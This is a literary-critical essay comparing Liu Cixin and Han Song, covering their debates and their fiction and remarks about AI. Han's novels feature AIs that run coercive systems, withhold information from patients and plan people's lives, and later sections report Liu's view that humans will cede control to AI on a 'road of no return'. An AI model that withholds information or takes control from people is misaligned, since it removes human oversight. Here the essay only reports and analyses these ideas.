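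Liu worries more about going too slowly. At a United Nations event for Chinese Language Day, he said that environmental protection and climate action were essential for the foreseeable future, but that a truly sustainable future required leaving Earth. UN News' *First Person* ran his remarks under the headline "Humanity must get out of the cradle". Yin and Wang quote a sharper argument he made elsewhere, that choosing environmental protection instead of space means giving up a hundred thousand Earths to live on one. They admire Liu but object that treating space as the final goal can make other kinds of engineering look unimportant, and they regret that he now rarely writes about large projects to repair the environment.

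In a friendly interview in April 2024, Liu told the state newspaper Global Times that he was a firm optimist about humanity's future, although he expected pitfalls on the way. He was predicting that people will survive and do well, which goes further than predicting that their machines will work. He had been much less cautious in a 2007 argument with a historian of science.

### Liu against Jiang Xiaoyuan

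In 2007, during a science fiction conference in Chengdu, Liu debated Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Liu later included the conversation, "Why Is Humanity Still Worth Saving?", in a collection of his essays. The contents page of a Russian edition, reproduced in Gorky (2024), describes it as "Liu Cixin against Jiang Xiaoyuan".

In a debate, Liu called himself an extreme believer in technology and said that it could solve every problem if it became advanced enough. Song cites this debate when he writes that Liu admits his loyalty to scientism, the view that science is the best or only guide to truth and action. Liu answered the usual objection, that technology makes people less human, by saying that human nature has always changed. He argued that we and Stone Age people would each think the other inhuman, so it makes little sense to treat our own nature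 as the standard.

Jiang said that science can't answer some questions, such as what life is for. Liu answered that science could remove the desire to ask them. Jiang was appalled. He thought that many technologies are neutral and can do good or harm depending on who uses them, but that a technology for removing this desire would be evil no matter who used it.

Liu then asked whether persuading someone with words was really any different from putting a chip in their brain. Jiang said that persuasion respects a person's free will. Liu changed the example to a machine that offered beliefs people could choose to take or refuse. Jiang accepted that, but said that users should be careful.

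Jiang clearly had the stronger argument, because a chip, unlike persuasion, doesn't give people reasons they can examine and reject. Liu's own fiction also supports Jiang's warning. In *The Dark Forest*, published the next year, soldiers volunteer for a machine meant to fix in their minds the belief that humanity will win the war. The inventor has secretly reversed it, so they come out certain of defeat.

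The two men then discussed catastrophe. Liu argued that ordinary morality can't handle some emergencies, and that technology might be used to organize people in ways such morality wouldn't allow, sacrificing some to save the rest. He mentioned Tom Godwin's story "The Cold Equations", in which a pilot has to throw a stowaway out of a spaceship because the ship doesn't have enough fuel for both of them. Jiang said that controlling people's minds would itself be a disaster, and that nobody should accept a disaster now to prevent one that might come later.

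Liu tried to settle the matter with a thought experiment. He asked Jiang to imagine that the two of them and the woman moderating their debate were the last people alive, and that they carried everything that remained of civilization. He then asked whether Jiang would eat her if the two men could not survive otherwise.

Jiang said no. Liu called this irresponsible, because Shakespeare, Einstein and Goethe would disappear with them. He argued that if the men acted inhumanly now, humanity in the moral sense might grow again later, but in an empty universe it could not. Jiang wanted all three to look for a way to survive together. Liu wouldn't allow this, since the experiment assumes that either two live or nobody does. Jiang then asked, borrowing a question from the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, why humanity is still worth saving. He thought people who ate her would have cut themselves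 off from Shakespeare and the others, so there would be nothing left to rescue.

As a plan for saving the species, Liu's has an obvious flaw, because the men would be eating the only woman and couldn't have children. But he could easily change the numbers without affecting his argument, which is that survivors can recover from a terrible act and the dead can't. Jiang denies that this kind of recovery is possible, or at least that it would restore what mattered. That seems too strong, since people have done appalling things to survive and their descendants have still read Shakespeare. However, Jiang is right that science can't decide the question. Science could establish that two people will live if they eat the third, but Liu also needs the moral premise that the survival of civilization outweighs her life, which doesn't come from science.

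In this debate, Liu expresses almost unlimited confidence in what technology can do. That is good support for calling him a technological optimist, although his main example is a situation in which cannibalism is the best available outcome.

### The panel at Taishan

Liu and Han spoke on a panel at the 2025 Taishan conference with Wang Jinkang and the younger writer Hai Ya. The literary scholar Yan Feng asked them how science fiction could tell China's stories well. 科幻创作如何讲好中国故事 ("How Science Fiction Can Tell China's Stories Well"; Wang Wenjie, 2026) contains edited extracts, in which each writer responds only to Yan.

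Liu said that American science fiction in its Golden Age focused on the stars and was full of energy. Its focus later shifted to human beings, including race, gender and the way technology alienates people, and it borrowed modernist and postmodern techniques. Liu called this maturity, but said the genre had lost much of its vitality. He wanted Chinese science fiction to recover that energy by looking further out into time and space. He also thought science fiction was best at showing what cultures have in common.

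Liu was talking about America and named nobody on the stage, so reading his remark as a comment on Han is an inference. The remark could apply to Han, who writes about alienation and uses experimental techniques. On the same panel, Han said that Lu Xun and avant-garde literature had perhaps influenced him more deeply than science fiction had, and that he had also read foreign postmodern writing. If Liu did have Han in mind, the remark would be in some tension with his praise of Han's work as the top of the pyramid, although he could admire Han and still not want the whole genre to follow him.

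Yan asked Han whether the strange worlds inside his subways and hospitals continued a surreal tradition that began with Lu Xun. Han said that Lu Xun's darkness had impressed him most, and gave examples such as a steamed bun soaked in human blood and a child eaten by wolves. He had felt the same darkness when he read about the mass execution on the ice in Liu's "The Wandering Earth", a scene the film leaves out, and he suggested that this was the world Lu Xun wrote about. For Han, the scene revealed something about science fiction and even about the universe, which he called dark, cold and desolate.

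In 2013 Han had contrasted Liu with less optimistic writers, but here he placed Liu in the same dark tradition as himself. The comparison suits the mood of the scene but fits the whole story less well. Liu shows that the people on the ice were right, and humanity continues its journey, which is more comfort than Lu Xun usually offers his readers.

When Yan asked whether there could also be a bright forest, Liu agreed that the world of *Three-Body* was dark and hopeless, but said this didn't make him a pessimist. He said a perfect universe would have no tension and would bore readers. He had chosen the dark setting because the story needed it, and he didn't believe the universe was really so cruel. He added that science fiction lays out possibilities and doesn't predict the future. Years earlier he had warned Kun Kun that anyone who tried to work out his character from his novels would get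 it completely wrong.

Liu's answer shows that a dark book doesn't prove its author is a pessimist. The same reasoning applies to hopeful stories in which engineers save the planet, so the evidence for Liu's optimism has to come mainly from what he says outside his fiction.

Han also said, more hopefully than his reputation would suggest, that he had always wanted to use science fiction to explore how people who face darkness and cold can get out and find a path. This is hard to reconcile with his description of *Subway* as a picture of no way out, unless he thinks people must see the trap clearly before they can look for an exit. He had once told Kun Kun that science fiction was a literature of escapism, of the weak, and of "resistance against despair". She called him a pessimist who believed in doomsday rumors, and noted that for more than ten years he had carried a survival pack everywhere,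 with water, compressed biscuits, a flashlight and a rope.

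## What their work and statements say about artificial intelligence

In Han's Hospital trilogy (2016–2018), a medical system takes over a country and eventually the universe, and an artificial intelligence (AI) runs the system for part of that time. Liu's first novel, *China 2185*, which he began in February 1989, is about dead people whose minds come back to life inside computers. Both men have also talked about AI in public, Liu at greater length and more recently than Han.

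### The hospital and its AI

In the first volume, *Hospital*, Yang Wei, a government worker who writes songs on the side, drinks a bottle of mineral water in a hotel and passes out from stomach pain. Two hotel employees take him to a hospital, where he has endless tests, never gets a diagnosis, and can't leave. According to Lai Pei-hsuan (2021) in 回到魯迅 ("Back to Lu Xun"), the official doctrine of this "Age of Medicine" is that everyone is ill, illness can't be cured, people must have treatment anyway, and having no illness is itself an illness. Patients leave only for another hospital or the morgue. The state uses big data to track everyone's genes and edits out the defects, and it may later add genes for patriotism and loyalty. Computers in this volume seem to be mainly a tool of the people in charge.

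In the second volume, *Exorcism*, Yang Wei wakes up decades older on a hospital ship in a red sea. According to the publisher's summary on Schweitzer Online, medical robots have replaced the doctors, and nobody can get information out of them. Yang Wei eventually finds a doctor, a professor who is neither quite alive nor quite dead. The AI that manages the system, Siming, shares its name with the Chinese god who decides how long people live. Lai notes that it has a "red envelope program", named after the cash that patients slip to their doctors.

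Siming wants to be a poet. It can't understand why doctors and patients keep killing each other for power, or why the wounded return to the fighting as soon as they've been treated. When it simulates the future, it finds that the universe is ill too. The universe created intelligent life to carry on after its own death, but has realized that humans are making it sicker, and it plans to destroy them and start again. Siming kills itself, but the humans barely notice and continue their war.

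Critics describe Siming differently. 重訪「新中國」未來 ("Revisiting the Future of 'New China'", 2021) stresses that once Siming becomes conscious, it starts living for itself, turns medicine into performance art and keeps everyone in treatment forever. Lai stresses Siming's despair at human cruelty. Both readings fit, since Siming can run a monstrous system and still be saner than the people in it. The hospital carries on after Siming's death, so it doesn't need Siming.

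By the third volume, *Dead Souls*, the hospital has moved to Mars and run out of living patients. The doctors resurrect dead ones, because the hospital can't exist without patients. Publishers Weekly's unfriendly review, *Dead Souls* (2024), mentions 3D printers that can produce human beings, and characters who argue about whether the year is 1976, 2049 or 2066. Han describes the hospital as a kind of automatic mind that rewrites its own history, repairs itself after every disaster and exists only to go on existing. At the end, copies of people's minds travel through space on a ship where a machine decides when each of them will die, and they can rebel only by dying on a date they choose.

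Han's trilogy is hard to interpret because each sequel changes what the earlier events were. *Exorcism* reveals that the events of *Hospital* were a story that doctors had put into Yang Wei's mind as a treatment, and *Dead Souls* reveals that both earlier volumes took place in his preserved consciousness. Michael Berry, who translated the trilogy, writes in The Paris Review's *Qishu* (2024) that he sometimes wondered whether a malfunctioning AI had composed it. He thinks the hospital can stand for the Communist Party or for China.

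The danger in the trilogy comes from the institution, which existed before its AI and outlives it. Song (2023), in a review of the English *Hospital*, calls Han's Sino-topia "a program that has no interest other than sustaining itself". Automation makes such an institution much harder to get rid of, since it no longer depends on any particular doctor, official or computer. The trilogy's foreign-rights listing, Frankfurt Rights' *Phantom*, accurately places the story in "the age of artificial intelligence", but the phrase may lead readers to expect a book about a dangerous machine.

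### Amando and the digital dead

Han had tried out a similar idea in *Mars over America* (2000), which is set in 2066. A conscious computer network called Amando allocates money, energy, materials and information for the world's ten billion people and does much of their thinking. Lai adds that it filters what they learn and plans their futures. The Chinese hand their lives over to Amando and prosper. The Americans refuse to do so completely because they value freedom and democracy, and end up in economic decline and civil war.

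Then Amando becomes conscious of its own life, develops something like schizophrenia and collapses. The Chinese government quickly switches to a backup system "with Chinese characteristics". The hero, a young Chinese Go champion, is stuck in America without the network and has to run his own life for the first time. Han's satire targets both the people who gave up their freedom and those who kept it, because those who kept it are much worse off.

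Liu's *China 2185* is about copies of human minds, so it concerns AI only loosely. A young engineer crosses Tiananmen Square at night, enters the mausoleum and scans Mao's brain cells. He revives Mao and five other dead men as software. An uprising soon breaks out in cyberspace and paralyzes the government, which suspects Mao. But Song points out that the rebel leader is one of the others, an ordinary old man who has copied himself millions of times.

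The copies found a republic that lasts 850 years by their own clock but only two hours in the outside world. One second outside is about six weeks inside, so the government can't keep up. It shuts down the entire internet, and the republic disappears. Afterward Mao's copy calmly tells the country's young female leader that immortality is the same thing as death. Song thinks that Liu neither celebrates the uprising nor condemns Mao. Liu leaves the reader with the uncomfortable question of whether the government has switched off a computer program or killed millions of people.

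The dead also supply the intelligence in Han's story "Regenerated Bricks" (2010), inspired by the 2008 Sichuan earthquake. Builders recycle the rubble, including human remains, into bricks that turn out to have artificial intelligence. The bricks are sent into space to build colonies, and new civilizations grow from them. Han acknowledges this progress but reminds readers that the bricks contain human remains, as people can still hear the dead whispering and weeping.

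Liu still takes digital minds seriously. In March 2026 he said that if he were writing "The Wandering Earth" today, he would add the option of uploading everyone to a server. The whole species would then fit inside a small machine and be much easier to save than a planet.

### Who ends up in charge

Liu made that remark at a forum on March 28, 2026, where he discussed AI with the technology investor Mi Lei, the astrophysicist Zhang Shuangnan, and Zhou Hongyi, who founded the internet security company 360. The journal *Science Writing Review* published the conversation as 现实的引力与想象的边界 ("The Gravity of Reality and the Borders of Imagination").

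Mi asked whether people who outsource their thinking to AI are evolving or degenerating. Liu said the question would soon hardly matter. People would first let AI handle repetitive tasks, then make more important decisions, and finally run much of society. He called this a road of no return. The AI might give the power back if people asked, but by then they probably wouldn't want it or know how to use it.

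Zhou expected AI to divide people. He said those who can build and manage AI will stay in control, while the rest may become its appendages. But his own experience with AI programmers suggests that even the managers may lose control. He had several working for him, and they wrote code faster than he could read it. He thought people would end up relying on AI to write, check and maintain software, and would forget how to do it themselves. This is a concrete example of Liu's road of no return, and it is more convincing than the general claim.

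Zhang was more hopeful. He said that machines had made up for weak muscles and slow legs, and that AI would now make up for poor memory and limited intelligence. He didn't believe it would really replace people, and he expected them to solve any problems once they recognized them. But he worried that beginners would no longer do the basic work through which experts learn their trade. If he's right, fewer people may be able to recognize the problems.

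Liu describes humanity giving up power to AI without mentioning any company or government that owns it. Han's fiction usually includes such an owner. Somebody gave Siming its red envelope program, and the Chinese state had a replacement ready when Amando failed. But Han doesn't always blame the owners. In his speech to Tencent, he described technology itself as escaping human control.

### Work and writing

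At the forum, Liu said that people who lose their jobs to AI would have no good option except to adapt. He thought only a minority would work, so society might have to give up the principle that those who don't work don't eat. He imagined that society might either fail to adjust and face unrest like that of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines during the Industrial Revolution, or successfully reform its economy and politics. He said it was hard to tell which outcome was the dangerous one. He worried about what would happen to human culture if most people sank into the comforts that technology provided, roughly as they do in the China of *Mars over America*.

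In October 2026, Liu told People's Daily in *A conversation with Liu Cixin* that he wasn't yet worried about AI replacing him, but was less sure about ten years from then. He asked what authors would be for if an AI could write something better in five minutes than a person could in five months. He uses AI mostly as a search tool and has never written fiction with it. He spends most of his creative time developing story concepts, and he thinks AI is still poor at producing truly original ones.

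The science fiction writer Baoshu made a similar point to Chen (2026) in *AI points to the future of Earth's civilization*, saying that AI could produce mediocre stories but could hardly help good writers produce better ones. Liu sounded more resigned at the forum in March. He said his generation of authors might have an honor that nobody could repeat, because everyone would know that a human had written their books, good or bad.

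Han told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been writing stories with the help of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. He was discouraged at first that it sometimes wrote better stories than he did, but he had come to see it as merely a tool. Eight years earlier he had invented Siming, a fictional AI with literary ambitions. Siming knows that it can never be Qu Yuan, the great poet of ancient China, and compares itself instead to Gu Cheng, a modern poet who killed his wife and himself.

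Han has a reputation for fearing technology and Liu for trusting it, but only Han has written with a chatbot. This is weak evidence of their general views, since a person can use a tool and distrust the industry behind it. Still, Han admitted that the chatbot had sometimes outdone him, whereas Liu thinks his most important skill is safe from AI for now.

### Is it a loss if AI replaces people?

Liu told People's Daily that most people worry about whether AI will replace or conquer humanity, but that he has "a strong affection for AI". He argued that humans evolved to survive in the wilderness and are not intelligent or tough enough to spread through the universe. He thinks AI could overcome these limits, so he sees it as the future of civilization on Earth. He said this future may not belong to humans but will still be meaningful.

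Liu gives little explanation for moving from the idea that AI could help people reach the stars to the idea that it could go instead of them, though people would have overcome their limits only in the first case. He also doesn't say what would make a future without humans meaningful, or to whom. His remarks at the forum suggest an answer. He said that any future without interstellar travel would be bleak, however pleasant it was otherwise. He seems to care more about whether civilization spreads than about who belongs to it. This fits the astronaut in "The Micro-Era", who gives up on bringing back his own kind of human.

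Liu is fond of AI, but he also sees danger in it. Chen's report on the same interview includes a remark missing from the English version in People's Daily, in which Liu called AI a philosophical "other", comparable to aliens. He said that if AI becomes far more intelligent while humans stay as they are, it will itself be the alien, and survival will be the first question. His novel *The Dark Forest* shows how badly an encounter with aliens can end.

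Han, too, has imagined a world that goes on without people. His novel *High-Speed Rail* (2012) ends with an indestructible train racing across an empty land, and Song notes that all the passengers are dead. Liu finds some comfort in a civilization that continues without humans, while Han makes it horrifying. But Liu hopes that his machines will explore the universe, whereas Han's train and hospital only keep themselves going, and Liu might well agree that a universe full of such machines would be worthless.

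In the Hospital trilogy, people also lose most of what they valued well before anyone replaces humanity. They survive and can even live forever, but they are only patients, and Lai argues that medicine can't save their souls. Liu's argument doesn't cover this possibility because he asks who will inherit civilization, and Han's patients are still officially in charge of it.

### What should people do?

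Liu has given two different answers about merging with AI. At the forum, Mi suggested that humans and machines would evolve together into a new being. Liu replied that this might just be something people tell themselves for comfort. He compared AI to an express train that passes in an instant and keeps pulling away, and he doubted that adding a small human part to something so much more intelligent would achieve much. He added that scientists know very little about how the brain produces memories or consciousness. Existing brain implants translate patterns of brain waves into commands, which is far from sending thoughts from one mind to another.

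In October he was more hopeful. Asked about the singularity, the point at which AI would rapidly overtake human intelligence, he told People's Daily that the idea may be too simple. He said humanity still has "many cards to play" and that the more likely outcome is that humans and AI will increasingly merge. He may have changed his mind in six months, or he may have wanted to sound encouraging in the Communist Party's main newspaper. Or he may expect people to merge with AI without thinking it will help them much. He gave more detailed reasons for his view in March, and he didn't address them in October.

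According to Chen, Liu said in October that as AI takes over technical work, the humanities will answer basic questions about human value. This fits poorly with his 2007 debate with Jiang Xiaoyuan, in which he suggested that science could remove people's desire to ask what life is for.

Han's advice comes mainly from the Tencent speech, which he gave ten months before the release of ChatGPT. In Pekingnology's English version, he described robots that sweep floors and hotel robots that soothe guests' emotions, but said that a world full of intelligent robots was still far off. He worried more about machines failing or being taken over. Hackers had easily broken into the control systems of smart cars in tests, which made it unclear who would be to blame for an accident. He expected the same trouble with drones and medical equipment. As machines become more like people and people more like machines,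 he said, everyone should stay humble and alert.

Han ended his speech by saying that human survival may depend on "mutual benevolence" between technology and the future. That's too vague to act on, although his advice to go slowly is clear enough. Liu's most practical suggestion is to change how society distributes income. Neither man says much about who should supervise AI companies, or how anyone could stop a system that had gone wrong. It would be unfair to treat Han's speech as his answer to the AI of 2026, since he gave it before the recent advances and his remarks from 2025 are mostly about his own writing.

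### Chinese imaginaries of AI

Scholars use the word "imaginary" for a shared picture of the future that shapes what a society expects from a technology. The history of the genre gives some reasons not to treat Liu and Han as the optimistic and dark halves of a Chinese imaginary of AI.

Chinese writers imagined thinking machines long before Han Song or Liu Cixin published anything. Song, Isaacson and Li (2024), in *Chinese Science Fiction*, list stories from the early 1960s such as Tong Enzheng's *Miracle of an Electric Brain* and *A Missing Robot*. Publishers treated the genre as children's literature, and writers responded closely to government policy on science. In 1956 the writer Zheng Wenguang said that science fiction should "depict the glorious future of humankind". The optimism of these stories is therefore better evidence of what the government wanted young people to think than of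 what the public thought.

Writers became more adventurous after Mao's death. Wei Yahua's "I've Decided to Divorce My Robot Wife" (1981), for example, is about how robots might change private life. But Song and colleagues stress that the genre was repeatedly interrupted, for so long each time that later writers owed little to earlier ones. Each revival drew on a different foreign source, such as Soviet fiction in the 1950s and British and American fiction after Mao. Siming therefore cannot be traced directly back to the electric brain of 1962, and it is hard to separate a purely Chinese idea of AI from the foreign books these writers had read.

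A recurring theme in recent work is that people may give up control because life is pleasant without it. It appears in Han's Amando and in Liu's warning about comfort. Song also finds it in *The Fat Years* (2009), a novel by the Hong Kong writer Chan Koonchung in which the government drugs the water supply to keep everyone cheerful. The theme isn't uniquely Chinese, since Chan's hero compares the plot to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Its recurrence suggests that some of these writers are less afraid of a robot revolt than of a system that most people like.

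The published work of Han and Liu can show which ideas are available to Chinese readers and, to some extent, which ideas the authorities will tolerate. The Communist Party's own newspaper printed Liu's view that the future may not belong to humans, and a Shanghai publisher brought out Han's trilogy. But two novelists can't represent more than a billion people, and publication doesn't show how many readers agree with them.

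Surveys are a better way to find out how the public feels about AI, but even a very optimistic result wouldn't show that Liu's novels caused the optimism. People may like AI because it saves them time at work, or because their incomes have risen as new technology has spread. To detect an effect of the books, researchers would have to compare readers with similar people who hadn't read them, preferably with surveys of both groups before and after the reading.

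Liu told People's Daily that many people had taken the darker ideas in *The Three-Body Problem* as a serious theory of how civilizations behave. He said he sometimes feels he has lit a fire he can no longer control, and that he might hesitate to include some of those ideas today.
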